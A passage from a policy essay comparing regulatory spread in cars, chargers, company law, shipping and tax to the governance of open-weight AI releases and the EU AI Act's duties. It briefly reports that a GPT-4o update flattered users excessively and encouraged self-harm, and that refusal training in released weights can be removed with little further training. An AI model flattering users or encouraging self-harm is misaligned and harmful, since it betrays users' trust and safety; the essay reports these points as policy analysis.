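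Siegmann and Anderljung treat this kind of incentive as a separate channel, called conditionality, because it works through governments and doesn't require companies to change first. It is also less one-sided than the term "Brussels effect" suggests. Schwartz (2019) found that the EU negotiated with each country, applied the adequacy test flexibly and accepted different ways of meeting it.

Resemblance between two laws doesn't prove that one caused the other. China's 2021 privacy law has much in common with the GDPR, but before it was adopted, Bradford doubted that EU law had much de jure influence there. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) examines how much of the similarity her theory can explain. In *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (2019), Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran studied a wave of privacy proposals in more than half of US states and concluded that the GDPR had mostly not shaped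 American law, though it had changed what companies did. California's law, for example, lets companies track people until they object, whereas EU law requires consent first.

A copied law may also have little effect. Brazil's statute requires consent for tracking cookies, much as EU law does, yet *Exploring the Cookieverse* found no measurable effect on these cookies. A difference in enforcement is one likely reason. Yu and colleagues count 833 fines in the EU, totaling about €3 billion, against companies that lacked a legal basis for using data. Brazil's penalties have mostly concerned data breaches.

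### California's car rules

California's car exhaust standards, which gave the California effect its name, spread more through legislation than through carmakers' choices. The state first set limits on exhaust in the 1960s to reduce smog. When Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars in 1967, it let California apply to the federal government for a waiver. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones if they copy them exactly.

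For years carmakers sold separate "California" and "49-state" versions of their cars, though people often say they built every car to California's standard. Frankenreiter quotes a 2006 book in which Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu say this of General Motors, on the grounds that a special California model would cost more. On Frankenreiter's reading, Vogel didn't make this claim, because his argument was about lobbying.

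The de jure effect was strong. New York and Massachusetts adopted California's emissions standards in the early 1990s, and more than a dozen states eventually adopted at least some of them. Each new state made it less worthwhile for carmakers to build a separate, dirtier version. In the late 1990s carmakers voluntarily agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide, partly because the threat of more state laws raised the prospect of a patchwork of programmes in the Northeast.

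Carmakers have also disagreed about which government to follow. In 2019, the first Trump administration was loosening federal standards and revoking part of California's authority. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California that year to meet a stricter standard nationwide, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the federal government in court. All seven faced similar production costs, so costs alone don't explain the split.

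The federal government restored California's authority in 2022. That year the state adopted a rule requiring zero-emission vehicles and plug-in hybrids to make up 35 per cent of new cars in the 2026 model year and all of them by 2035. Eleven other states adopted it. The federal government granted a waiver for the rule in December 2024, but Congress voted to cancel it. President Trump signed that resolution in June 2025, along with two others cancelling waivers for trucks. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress couldn't use its procedure for overturning federal rules to cancel a waiver. Older waivers remained, but the resolutions bar the government from granting waivers substantially the same as the cancelled ones unless Congress passes a new law.

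In 2023, truck makers promised California that they would follow its standards in the state even if someone challenged its legal authority. Two months after the resolutions, four of them asked a court to release them from that promise, though they still had the same customers and factories. California's influence had depended on federal permission, which the EU doesn't need for its own rules.

### The common charger and the app store

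The EU's charger law is a clearer case of de facto spread. Apple launched the iPhone 15 with a USB-C port in September 2023, more than a year before the rule applied to new phones on 28 December 2024. Selling a version with the old connector in other markets would have required different parts, accessories and stock, and few customers would have paid extra for it.

Apple would probably have switched the iPhone to USB-C eventually. It had used USB-C on laptops since 2015 and on some iPads since 2018, and most rival phones already had it. But Apple had opposed the EU law requiring it, and in October 2022 a senior executive said the company would have to comply. The law therefore probably determined at least the timing of the switch, and its effect outside Europe was mainly on Apple's products.

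Apple didn't apply the EU's USB-C rule to every phone it sold worldwide. At the deadline, it stopped selling the iPhone 14 and iPhone SE in the EU because they had the old connector, but it kept selling them in the US for about two more months. Apple had already designed and built these phones, so selling them in only some countries cost it little. There has also been some de jure spread. Saudi Arabia, for instance, began requiring USB-C on new phones in January 2025.

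Apple applied another EU rule to the same phones only within the EU. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms, required Apple to allow rival app stores. In March 2024 Apple opened the iPhone to them in the EU only, using the customer's account and location to decide who qualified. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted in 2022 that much of this law would have little de facto effect outside the EU, because treating markets differently would cost little. Japanese customers got rival stores in December 2025, when Japan's own law took effect.

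The charging port spread because Apple had one production line for the new phone, while the app store rule stayed in Europe because software could check where each customer was. The other cases mostly fit this pattern, but physical products can differ by market and software changes can spread. Carmakers built two versions of their cars for years because the California market was large enough to justify it. A website that removes a tracker from its basic design removes it for everyone, which may be why Peukert and colleagues found some spread in website connections while Frankenreiter found little in legal rights. Companies tend to keep a strict rule within its own market when they can tell which customers it protects and can give the others something else at little cost. A website can usually do this, but the publisher of a freely downloadable file cannot.

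## Evidence from company law, pollution, shipping and tax

Critics have accused governments of racing to the bottom most often in company law, pollution, shipping and tax. In these fields, a firm can escape a strict rule by changing its legal registration, moving its factory, reflagging its ships or shifting its profits. Lenient jurisdictions have won the competition for this business in some cases and lost it in others.

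### Delaware and the market for company law

An American company can incorporate, or register as a legal entity, in any state, regardless of where it does business. That state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. To switch to another state's law, a company mainly needs its shareholders' approval and some paperwork, and no employee has to move. Most large American companies have chosen Delaware. From 1966 to 2000, their fees supplied an average of 17 per cent of the state's tax revenue (Romano 2014, *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*), so Delaware has a strong reason to satisfy them.

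In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that competition between states for incorporations had produced a "race for the bottom". Managers decide where a company incorporates, so in his view states competed by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose legal home let managers take advantage of shareholders. The company would find it harder to raise money, and a bidder could buy it cheaply and replace its managers, so managers who wanted to keep their jobs would choose a state whose law investors liked.

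A company's share price should fall when it announces a move to a new state if Cary was right, and rise if Winter was. Romano reviews eight studies that compared share prices around such announcements with the prices expected without them. All eight found gains, averaging 1.28 per cent, and five of the gains were statistically significant. Other researchers compared companies already in Delaware with companies elsewhere. Daines found that the market valued Delaware companies about 5 per cent more highly, relative to the cost of replacing their assets. Subramanian, using data from later years, found a gap of 2.8 per cent that had disappeared by the end of the 1990s. These comparisons between companies are weaker evidence, because better companies may be more likely to choose Delaware.

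Romano sides with Winter, and the evidence on ordinary company law supports her. Takeover law is harder to defend, because a manager facing a hostile bid expects to lose the job anyway and has little reason to worry about the share price afterwards. More than forty states passed laws that hinder takeovers, often at the request of a local company that was a target. But when Pennsylvania passed an unusually severe law, investors pressed managers to opt out, and most listed companies there did.

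Some scholars doubt that states compete much. Kahan and Kamar pointed out in 2002 that most states make no effort to attract companies from elsewhere. Romano answers that they compete to keep the companies they have. In 1985 a Delaware court held directors liable for approving a merger without informing themselves properly, at a time when liability insurance was already hard to get. By 1987, thirty-five states, including Delaware, had changed their laws to protect directors. In several, the legislative record shows that the aim was to stop local companies from moving to Delaware.

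Delaware now faces the same pressure. In early 2024 one of its courts struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and the start of July 2026, mostly for Texas or Nevada, while five moved in. Dell left for Texas in June 2026, and ExxonMobil moved there from New Jersey days later.

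Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets companies block certain lawsuits by shareholders who own less than a set stake. Delaware also loosened its law through Senate Bill 21, which gave controlling shareholders more protection when they make deals with their own companies and made it harder for investors to demand internal records. The state's supreme court upheld the bill in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later*. As the theory of regulatory competition predicts, Delaware's legislature responded with a more lenient law after a strict ruling drove companies away.

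Few companies have left still, compared with the roughly 3,600 listed companies of that size that have their headquarters in the United States. Delaware's share of new listings of that size also rose from 77 per cent in 2025 to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026, although SpaceX, by far the largest, chose Texas. Foley & Lardner, some of whose partners worked on the Texas law, find that most companies proposing to leave have a founder or another shareholder in control. Michael Dell, for example, held 78 per cent of the votes on Dell's move. Winter's argument is weakest for these companies, because nobody can take them over against the controller's wishes. But ExxonMobil has no controlling shareholder, and its shareholders approved its move with 71 per cent of the vote.

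Nevada may fit Cary's argument better. The legal scholar Michal Barzuza argues that the state deliberately sells managers protection from lawsuits, and companies registered there have to correct their published accounts more often. Larry Ribstein offered a kinder explanation, that small companies may reasonably want to avoid the cost of frivolous suits.

Few things in law are easier to move than a company's registration, yet the race to Delaware did shareholders little visible harm, because the investors who would suffer from a bad company law also set the share price. Romano argues that company law has no significant effect on anyone else. Releasing a dangerous model does affect other people, and the developer's share price will fall only as far as investors expect the company to pay for the damage. AI developers are also less mobile than this example suggests. A developer that moves its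 registration from Delaware to Texas remains under the same federal government, and Manus's technology remained subject to Chinese control even with the company's headquarters in Singapore.

### Factories and pollution havens

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, freer trade moves dirty industry to countries with weak environmental rules. Governments elsewhere may then hesitate to tighten theirs. Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* treats the hypothesis as a chain of claims that researchers can test one at a time. For the hypothesis to hold, strict rules have to raise costs, those costs have to change where firms produce, and enough production has to move to affect pollution.

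The evidence supports the early links reasonably well. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. But for the average industry, the change in net imports due to regulation equalled only about 10 per cent of the growth in trade.

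The evidence for a race between governments is weaker. *The Environment and Globalization*, a survey by the economist Jeffrey Frankel, reports little statistical evidence that, on average across countries, openness to trade undermines environmental regulation in this way. Trade seems, if anything, to have reduced some air pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide. An average across countries could hide a race in a few industries, but it counts against a general race to the bottom.

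Cost is one reason the effect is small. If pollution rules add $2 to every $100 of a factory's costs, and moving abroad would add $5 in freight and lost suppliers, the factory stays. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that pollution control is a small part of total costs in most American industries, and that the industries where it costs most are the hardest to move. Rising income is another reason, according to a report on trade and the environment by the WTO, which administers the main world trade agreements. People will pay more for cleaner production as they get richer, so a country that gains industry may tighten its rules as its income rises, unless polluters have captured its politics.

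A leading AI developer is about as hard to relocate as a steelworks, so few would leave a country to avoid a few million dollars' worth of required tests. More might leave over a ban or a year's delay. But unlike steel, a published model has no freight costs, so a developer that stays in a lenient country can supply everyone from there.

Much of the smoke from a dirty factory falls on nearby voters, who can demand tighter rules, whereas a dangerous open-weight release may mostly harm people abroad. Frankel notes that world trade rulings let countries, on certain conditions, restrict imported goods because of how they were made. This remedy works only if officials can stop the goods somewhere.

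### Flags of convenience and the power of ports

Shipping is the closest parallel to open-weight release. An owner can choose a lenient country's law without moving the ship there, and the ship then travels the world under that law.

International law treats a ship as part of the country whose flag it flies, so that country's safety, labour and environmental rules apply on board. The ship is supposed to have a "genuine link" to that country, but countries that offer flags of convenience sell registration to foreign owners without one. For example, a Greek company can register a ship in Liberia that will never call there. Such flags covered 19.6 per cent of the world's container-ship tonnage in 1980 and 82.3 per cent in 2019 (Vuillemey, 2020, *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*).

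At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45 per cent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

Vuillemey followed 1,715 large ships that ended their working lives between 2000 and 2019 to test whether owners changed flags to save money. Owners were more likely to adopt a flag of convenience when freight rates were low. A company was also more likely to reflag its other ships in the three months after it lost one at sea. Both findings suggest that owners change flags to cut costs, though some of the saving may come from lower taxes rather than weaker safety rules. Scrapping is a clearer case of evasion.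 Many owners sell an old ship to a third party, which gives it a new flag just for its last voyage to the breakers' beach. This was rare in the early 2000s, but by 2019 it was done with 55.2 per cent of ships sent for scrap.

Governments that disliked these rules couldn't change Liberian law, but they could inspect ships in their own ports. After a series of accidents in the late twentieth century, European countries and later Canada agreed to coordinate such inspections, under what is known as the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Inspectors can detain a ship of any flag until its owner fixes serious faults, and can ban it from the region's ports. They carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, which led to 688 detentions (4.18 per cent) and 19 bans, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). It also ranks flags on white, grey and black lists by their ships' records over three years:

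| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest registries are all on the white list, which is surprising if they compete by being lax. One explanation is that a flag's record affects every ship that flies it. Only ships with a white-listed flag can qualify as low-risk, and low-risk ships are inspected less often. When a registry lets its standards slip, its customers therefore lose time in port. *Flagging Standards* (DeSombre, 2006) concludes that pressure of this kind, from ports, unions and international bodies, pushed open registries to raise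 their standards. Traditional maritime countries meanwhile lowered theirs somewhat, so standards converged toward the middle rather than the bottom.

Inspections also seem to improve the ships themselves. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, examined 874 repeat inspections and found that reported faults fell by 63 per cent from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall may be chance, since a ship will often do better after an unusually bad inspection anyway. The evidence on accidents is mixed. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, could measure an effect on very serious casualties but not on lesser ones.

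The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and so escape its inspections. Many of the worst now fly flags they have no right to use. The UN's shipping agency has identified 587 ships flying false flags (Schuler, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, 2026). In November 2026 an EU naval mission boarded one such tanker, the *Midag*, in the Mediterranean and confirmed that its flag was false, then let it sail on. A maritime expert quoted in The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026) said that the mission had nowhere to take detained tankers.

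Published weights are like the *Midag* because they can reach their users without calling at a port. The closest equivalents to ports are the companies that host or install a model, since they have offices and customers in the strict country and a government can inspect them. But port inspection works by making the fleet safer on average, even if inspectors miss a bad tanker. If they miss one untested model, everybody can get a copy.

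However, AI developers are hard to move, so they are more like shipyards than shipowners. UNCTAD reports that China, South Korea and Japan built 91 per cent of the ship tonnage completed in 2025, so those three governments could greatly influence how ships are built, whatever flags the ships later fly.

### The global minimum tax

Companies can move profits even more easily than shipowners can change flags. A company can transfer its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them, which shifts profit to that country. Governments competed for these profits by cutting their tax rates. Among the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the average rate on company profits fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to about 24 per cent in the early 2020s. Competition wasn't the only cause, and many governments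 made up some of the revenue by removing deductions.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax on large multinational groups. Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package* describes it as an effective rate of at least 15 per cent in every jurisdiction where a group operates. Say that a group makes a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays 5 there, which is 10 short of the minimum. (The actual rules first exclude some profit linked to staff and buildings.) There are three ways to collect the missing 10:

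1. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can, under the income inclusion rule.
3. If the parent's country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can, under the undertaxed profits rule.

The group pays 15 whichever government collects the tax, so the low rate no longer attracts it. The low-tax country also loses by holding out, because another government collects the 10 that it doesn't. Agreements between governments usually fail if a few refuse to join, since those few can then attract everyone else's firms. The undertaxed profits rule was meant to prevent this by letting other countries tax a group even if neither the low-tax country nor the group's own government had adopted the tax.

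The United States, which had the most companies to protect, objected. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rule to American companies, but dropped it after the G7 group of large economies agreed to an exemption. In January 2026 the wider group of countries behind the global minimum tax, which has 147 members according to RSM, approved the exemption. American multinationals are now exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, but still owe domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). The official justification is that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits robustly enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). No other country qualified at the time.

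If the group in the example is American, the low-tax country can still collect the missing 10. If it doesn't, no other country can collect it under the global rules, and any further tax the group owes depends on American law. The low-tax country can therefore compete for American groups again by keeping its rate low. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expects domestic top-up taxes to become the main way to enforce the minimum in most cases. That would leave enforcement largely to the countries where the profits are booked, some of which built their economies on low rates.

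A group of strict countries could try something similar with weights, by fining any developer that publishes an untested model anywhere in the world. As with the minimum tax, the penalty would work only on companies with money those countries can reach. Timing is a bigger problem. Another government can collect a tax shortfall a year late and still get the full amount, but if it tests a model a year after publication, people will already have been using the weights for a year.

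The American exemption also suggests that the United States and China could weaken such a scheme. The United States won its exemption because other governments wanted to avoid a fight over tax with the world's largest economy. The most capable open-weight developers are in these two countries, which are also the best placed to demand the same treatment.

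## Why released weights differ from goods sold across a border

A published model can reach a country without passing through any of the companies and offices that handle an imported car before anyone drives it. Those steps give the country far more power over imported cars than port inspectors have over a ship registered in Liberia. The inspectors still have some power, because the ship has to dock somewhere.

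### From the factory to the driver

Suppose a Korean carmaker wants to sell a new model in Germany. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), it needs type approval first. A laboratory tests the design, and a national authority certifies that it meets EU rules. Other EU countries must then accept the car, and none may let anyone sell or register a car that doesn't comply.

The cars then cross the border, where EU law requires authorities to hold any product that arrives with missing documents or false markings. EU law also requires the importer, a company or person based in the EU, to check that the design has a valid certificate and that each car comes with its own. A dealer sells the car, and the buyer has to register it before driving it on public roads.

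Officials keep their power after the sale. They can enter a company's premises, take samples for testing and withdraw the design's approval. If a part turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer can recall the cars, and registration records help it find the owners. Giving the cars away wouldn't exempt the carmaker, because the European Union (2024) applies the same rules to anything a business supplies free of charge.

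### From the upload to the user

Suppose a developer in Beijing publishes a model that an engineer in Munich wants to use. The developer doesn't need a European certificate to upload the file. At this point the Chinese government has the most power over the release, followed by the government of the country where the hosting site is based.

Hugging Face is based in the United States, where the constitution may protect publishing weights in a way that it doesn't protect selling cars. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech. If they do, courts might strike down a law that required a licence to publish them.

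Other people soon copy released weights to new accounts and sites. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that users had repackaged each altered model in its study 2.4 times on average, so taking down one copy doesn't remove the model.

An engineer in Germany who downloads a model's weights is in effect her own importer. There is no shipment for border officials to hold and no dealer to inspect. Germany could order internet providers to block the hosting site, but that would cut off thousands of harmless models and leave copies on other sites. A government could also make hosting sites check who is downloading, but a Just Security article on American export controls argues that such checks would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

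The engineer may go on to fine-tune the model and share the result. A modified car still has to undergo roadworthiness tests, but modified models face no routine inspection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models are often modified many times in different countries, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible for any harm.

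According to Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders*, the EU's AI Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, such as running a model privately at home, which officials could only police through large-scale surveillance. The law relies instead on the duties of the companies that develop and supply AI, and on criminal law.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not have reversed.

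Physical goods can also be hard to remove once they are in use. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese equipment out of rural American telecom networks, but approved costs later reached $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished after six years (Sharma, 2026, in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Officials can at least locate such equipment, whereas weights, Sharma writes, can't be "embargoed like equipment or ripped out like radios".

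### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford developed her theory mainly from goods and services whose sellers have to enter the strictly regulated market. Published weights meet some of the theory's conditions better than cars do and others much worse.

**Market size.** Bradford measures a market's power by the sales an exporter would lose by leaving it. By that measure, a million free downloads in Europe give the EU no power over a developer that earns nothing from them. Only income that depends on European customers counts, and two developers with equally capable models may earn very different amounts of it. The market-size condition can therefore hold for one developer and fail for another, however large the European economy is.

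Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity includes both the expertise to write rules and the power to shut out products that break them. The EU has the expertise to write rules for models, and open weights make it easier to check whether developers follow them. Officials can download the file and test it for as long as they like, whereas the developer of a closed model can limit what outsiders see. But although the EU can fine a company with European offices or block its paid services, it can't realistically keep the file out.

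The EU can write rules for weights that are as strict as its rules for cars, but other governments' rules can also spread through the weights themselves. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that Chinese AI rules might reach other countries through Chinese companies' exports, and open-weight models have since become a major export. If a Chinese developer trains its model to avoid subjects its government restricts, people in Europe who download it get a model that avoids them too. They can retrain it, but many won't bother.

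**Inelastic targets.** European users are still unlikely to move abroad, but a developer no longer has to enter Europe to reach them. A European would have to move abroad to drive a car that EU law forbids, but can get a forbidden model from abroad without leaving home.

In an interview published as *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that non-divisibility is the most important condition for the analysis in her theory. Released weights meet this condition almost perfectly, but in her main examples, the company with the indivisible product also needs something from Europe.

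One of these examples is a flight from San Francisco to London, which was then in the EU. Only 9 per cent of the flight's emissions occur in EU airspace, but under the EU's original carbon trading scheme, the airline needed permits for the whole journey because the plane landed at a European airport. An airline that refused could face a fine or a ban from European airports. Other governments objected, and the EU suspended the rule for most intercontinental flights in 2012. A model file is as hard to divide between jurisdictions as a flight, but its developer doesn't need access to anything like a European airport to release it.

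Non-divisibility, meaning that everyone gets the same file, can contribute to either the Brussels effect or a race to the bottom. A developer that needs European customers has to make the file comply with EU rules, so the rest of the world gets the compliant file too. A developer that doesn't need them can publish a file that breaks those rules, and Europeans can still download it.

### How much European income is enough

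In the earlier example, a firm earned 30 in the strict market and 70 elsewhere, and did best by selling one strict version everywhere. Now suppose the firm is an open-weight developer that earns only 2 in the strict market. As before, complying costs 4, making a second version costs 3, and offering only the strict version loses 2 in sales elsewhere.

- One strict version yields 2 + 70 − 4 − 2 = 66.
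- Two versions yield 2 + 70 − 4 − 3 = 65.
- Ignoring the strict market yields 70.

The developer does best by ignoring the strict market, which yields 70. If it earned R there, releasing one strict version would yield R + 64. It will therefore comply if R is more than 6 and ignore the rule if R is less.

A carmaker with the same costs and sales would make the same choice and earn the same 70. But the strict country's residents would end up with something different:

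| The firm's choice | If it makes cars, residents can get | If it publishes weights, residents can get |
|---|---|---|
| One strict version | The strict car | The strict file |
| Two versions | The strict car | Either file |
| Ignore the strict market | No car from this firm | The looser file |

A country with strict car standards gets the protection it wanted whatever the manufacturer decides, though it may lose a supplier. Strict rules on open weights protect a country only if the developer follows them in every version it releases. A separate strict version for Europe would give careful European companies something lawful to use, but it wouldn't protect Europe from anyone who preferred the looser one.

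The break-even figure of 6 is correct only if the developer is certain to lose its strict-market income when it ignores the rule. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that regulators will cut off its sales, it must earn 30 there for its expected loss to reach 6. At those odds, even the firm in the original example would have no reason to comply.

Other countries can strengthen the rule by adopting it. Suppose countries where the developer earns 5 of its other 70 pass the same rule and enforce it fully. The developer now earns 65 if it ignores all the strict countries and still earns 66 if it releases one strict version, so it complies, even though none of these countries was important enough on its own to change its decision.

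Cheaper compliance would also help. If the required tests cost 1 instead of 4, the developer would break even at 3 instead of 6. A regulator could reduce the cost further by accepting tests the developer had already run for another government.

### Duties that travel with the file

Some duties improve the model file or what people know about it. If a developer carries out these duties for its European customers, users in Brazil also benefit, at almost no extra cost. Other duties depend on someone controlling access to the model, so they protect only people whose provider carries them out.

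Work done before a model's release carries over best from one country to another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything developers do before releasing a model matters more because they can't reverse the release.

| Duty | What people in other countries get | Can a user get around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish documentation and test results | The same information | No, but it may not describe an altered model |
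| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | A model that knows less about it | Yes, but only by adding the missing knowledge |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | The same refusals | Yes, often with little further training |
| Filter requests and answers | Nothing, unless their own host uses the filter | Yes, by running the model without it |
| Check who the customers are | Nothing | Yes, by downloading the file |
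| Withhold the weights | Nothing, if someone else publishes a similar model | Yes, by using that model |

Filtering the training data is promising because, as Casper and colleagues explain, it is hard to remove knowledge from a model once it has learned it. They cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it threw out many harmless documents.

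Filtering doesn't always work. Another team found it ineffective in an experiment on gpt-oss. It is also unclear how well filtering can limit hacking ability, since the same knowledge helps people defend computers. A European rule requiring filtering might therefore give the whole world a model that knew less about dangerous biology, but it would be less likely to reduce what the model knew about cyberattacks.

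A single developer can undermine a ban on release much more easily than a testing requirement. Suppose that ten developers can build similar models. If nine of them test their models because EU law requires it, users of those nine models benefit, even though the tenth developer publishes an untested one. If nine obey a ban on release and the tenth doesn't, a model of that kind is public anyway, and the nine have given up their releases for little more than perhaps a few months' delay.

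Obeying a ban is also likely to cost a developer more than running tests. Suppose 20 of the 70 a developer earns outside the strict market comes from publishing its weights, because people who try the free model go on to buy its services. Withholding the weights would cost it that 20, so it would obey only if it earned more than 20 in the strict market, compared with 6 under the testing rule.

A testing rule can become a ban if it forbids developers to publish models that fail. A developer whose model fails must then withhold it or ignore the law. A duty to run the tests and publish the results is easier to obey, so it is more likely to spread. But the results only warn people about a dangerous model, and the developer is still allowed to publish it.

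### What a strict government can still reach

The example in which the developer earns only 2 may understate how much the strict market matters, because some of the largest open-weight developers have a lot of income to protect. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud service, according to Sharma, and that service's AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in new infrastructure. Moonshot's income from paid access to its models has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. If a developer earned enough of this money in Europe, or hoped to soon, a European rule could change what the developer released worldwide.

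Developers also want large customers to trust them. A bank that plans to build on a model for years will care about the developer's next release too, so a developer that breaks the bank's local law risks losing future sales as well as the current one. In the 2021 interview, Bradford said that some companies follow a strict rule everywhere because they don't want customers elsewhere to feel less protected than Europeans. This pressure may be stronger for open weights, since outside researchers can test them and publish the results.

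But a developer may have no valuable European customers, for example if it is a university group or a company that earns nearly all its money at home. Even a developer with valuable European contracts may be able to keep them by selling Europeans a compliant hosted service while posting weights that don't meet EU rules for anyone to download. The EU can prevent this only if it makes the right to sell the service depend on what the developer publishes, and is willing to enforce that condition.

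A second kind of leverage comes from hardware. The largest open-weight models need data centres, which have identifiable owners and fixed locations. A government can order those owners to stop offering a model much more easily than it can stop a download. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often the best placed to deal with misuse. When Sharma wrote in September, the US government was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

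Such an order would affect many users, because few people can run a model of Kimi K3's size on their own equipment. It would have less effect on smaller open-weight models, which, as Hedlin notes, can run on a personal device. It also wouldn't apply to data centres in other countries, which can serve customers over the internet. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that restricting access alone moves the risk to places governments find harder to see and control. It proposes trials of chips that can verify how they are used, starting with voluntary adoption. If most chipmakers adopted such a system, governments might be able to control large models in data centres without controlling the weight files, but the proposal is still at the pilot stage.

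Lawful businesses also have reasons to avoid a model that they aren't allowed to use. A hospital has insurers and auditors, and its patients can sue it. A free download isn't worth much to the hospital if it could lose its operating licence for using it. Some developers' model licences also exclude certain regions. Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy. Sharma reports that every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has passed works through government purchasing, including an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. She adds that a ban on downloads might not be lawful.

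Pressure on businesses works well when a rule is meant to protect their customers and staff. If the EU wants to stop employers from using an unreliable model to screen job applicants, it can fine the employers without having to remove the model from the internet. The developer may then improve the model to win those employers back, which would also benefit applicants in other countries.

Restricting market access works badly against people who intend to break the law anyway or who live under another government. Amodei (2026) writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that barring American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't address his main fear, that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for repression or to gain lasting military superiority. Similarly, a ransomware gang outside the EU could run a published model on a server there and use it to attack a hospital in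 Munich, even if the hospital and all its suppliers had followed European law.

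## What EU law asks of an open-weight model released elsewhere

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model, one able to do a wide range of tasks, on the EU market, even if the company has no office, staff or servers in Europe. Whether the Act covers an open-weight model released in Beijing therefore depends on what "placing on the market" means. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the officials who enforce the Act interpret that phrase. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and no developer of an open-weight model has yet asked it for one.

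### When an upload enters the EU market

A developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use there as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The Commission's examples include offering the model through a programming interface, building it into a phone app and uploading it to a public repository for direct download. So a company that posts free weights on Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them, has normally placed the model on the EU market, even if it has no European customers. That company, rather than the site that hosts the file, is the "provider", the Act's term for the party that must fulfil the duties.

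It is not entirely clear whether universities and charities meet the requirement of a commercial activity. When the Commission chose its size threshold for general-purpose models, it left out several models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, because it thought they were not representative of the models the Act should cover. That suggests a university group could publish weights without becoming a provider, but the Commission wants to judge each case separately.

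The size threshold is low. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much computing power. A chess program or a weather model falls outside the definition, however much computing power its training took, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

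### What developers owe

The Act puts the most duties on the most capable models and the fewest on smaller open-source ones. This is how the main duties apply to a developer based outside the EU:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
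| Appoint a representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, and assess and reduce its risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

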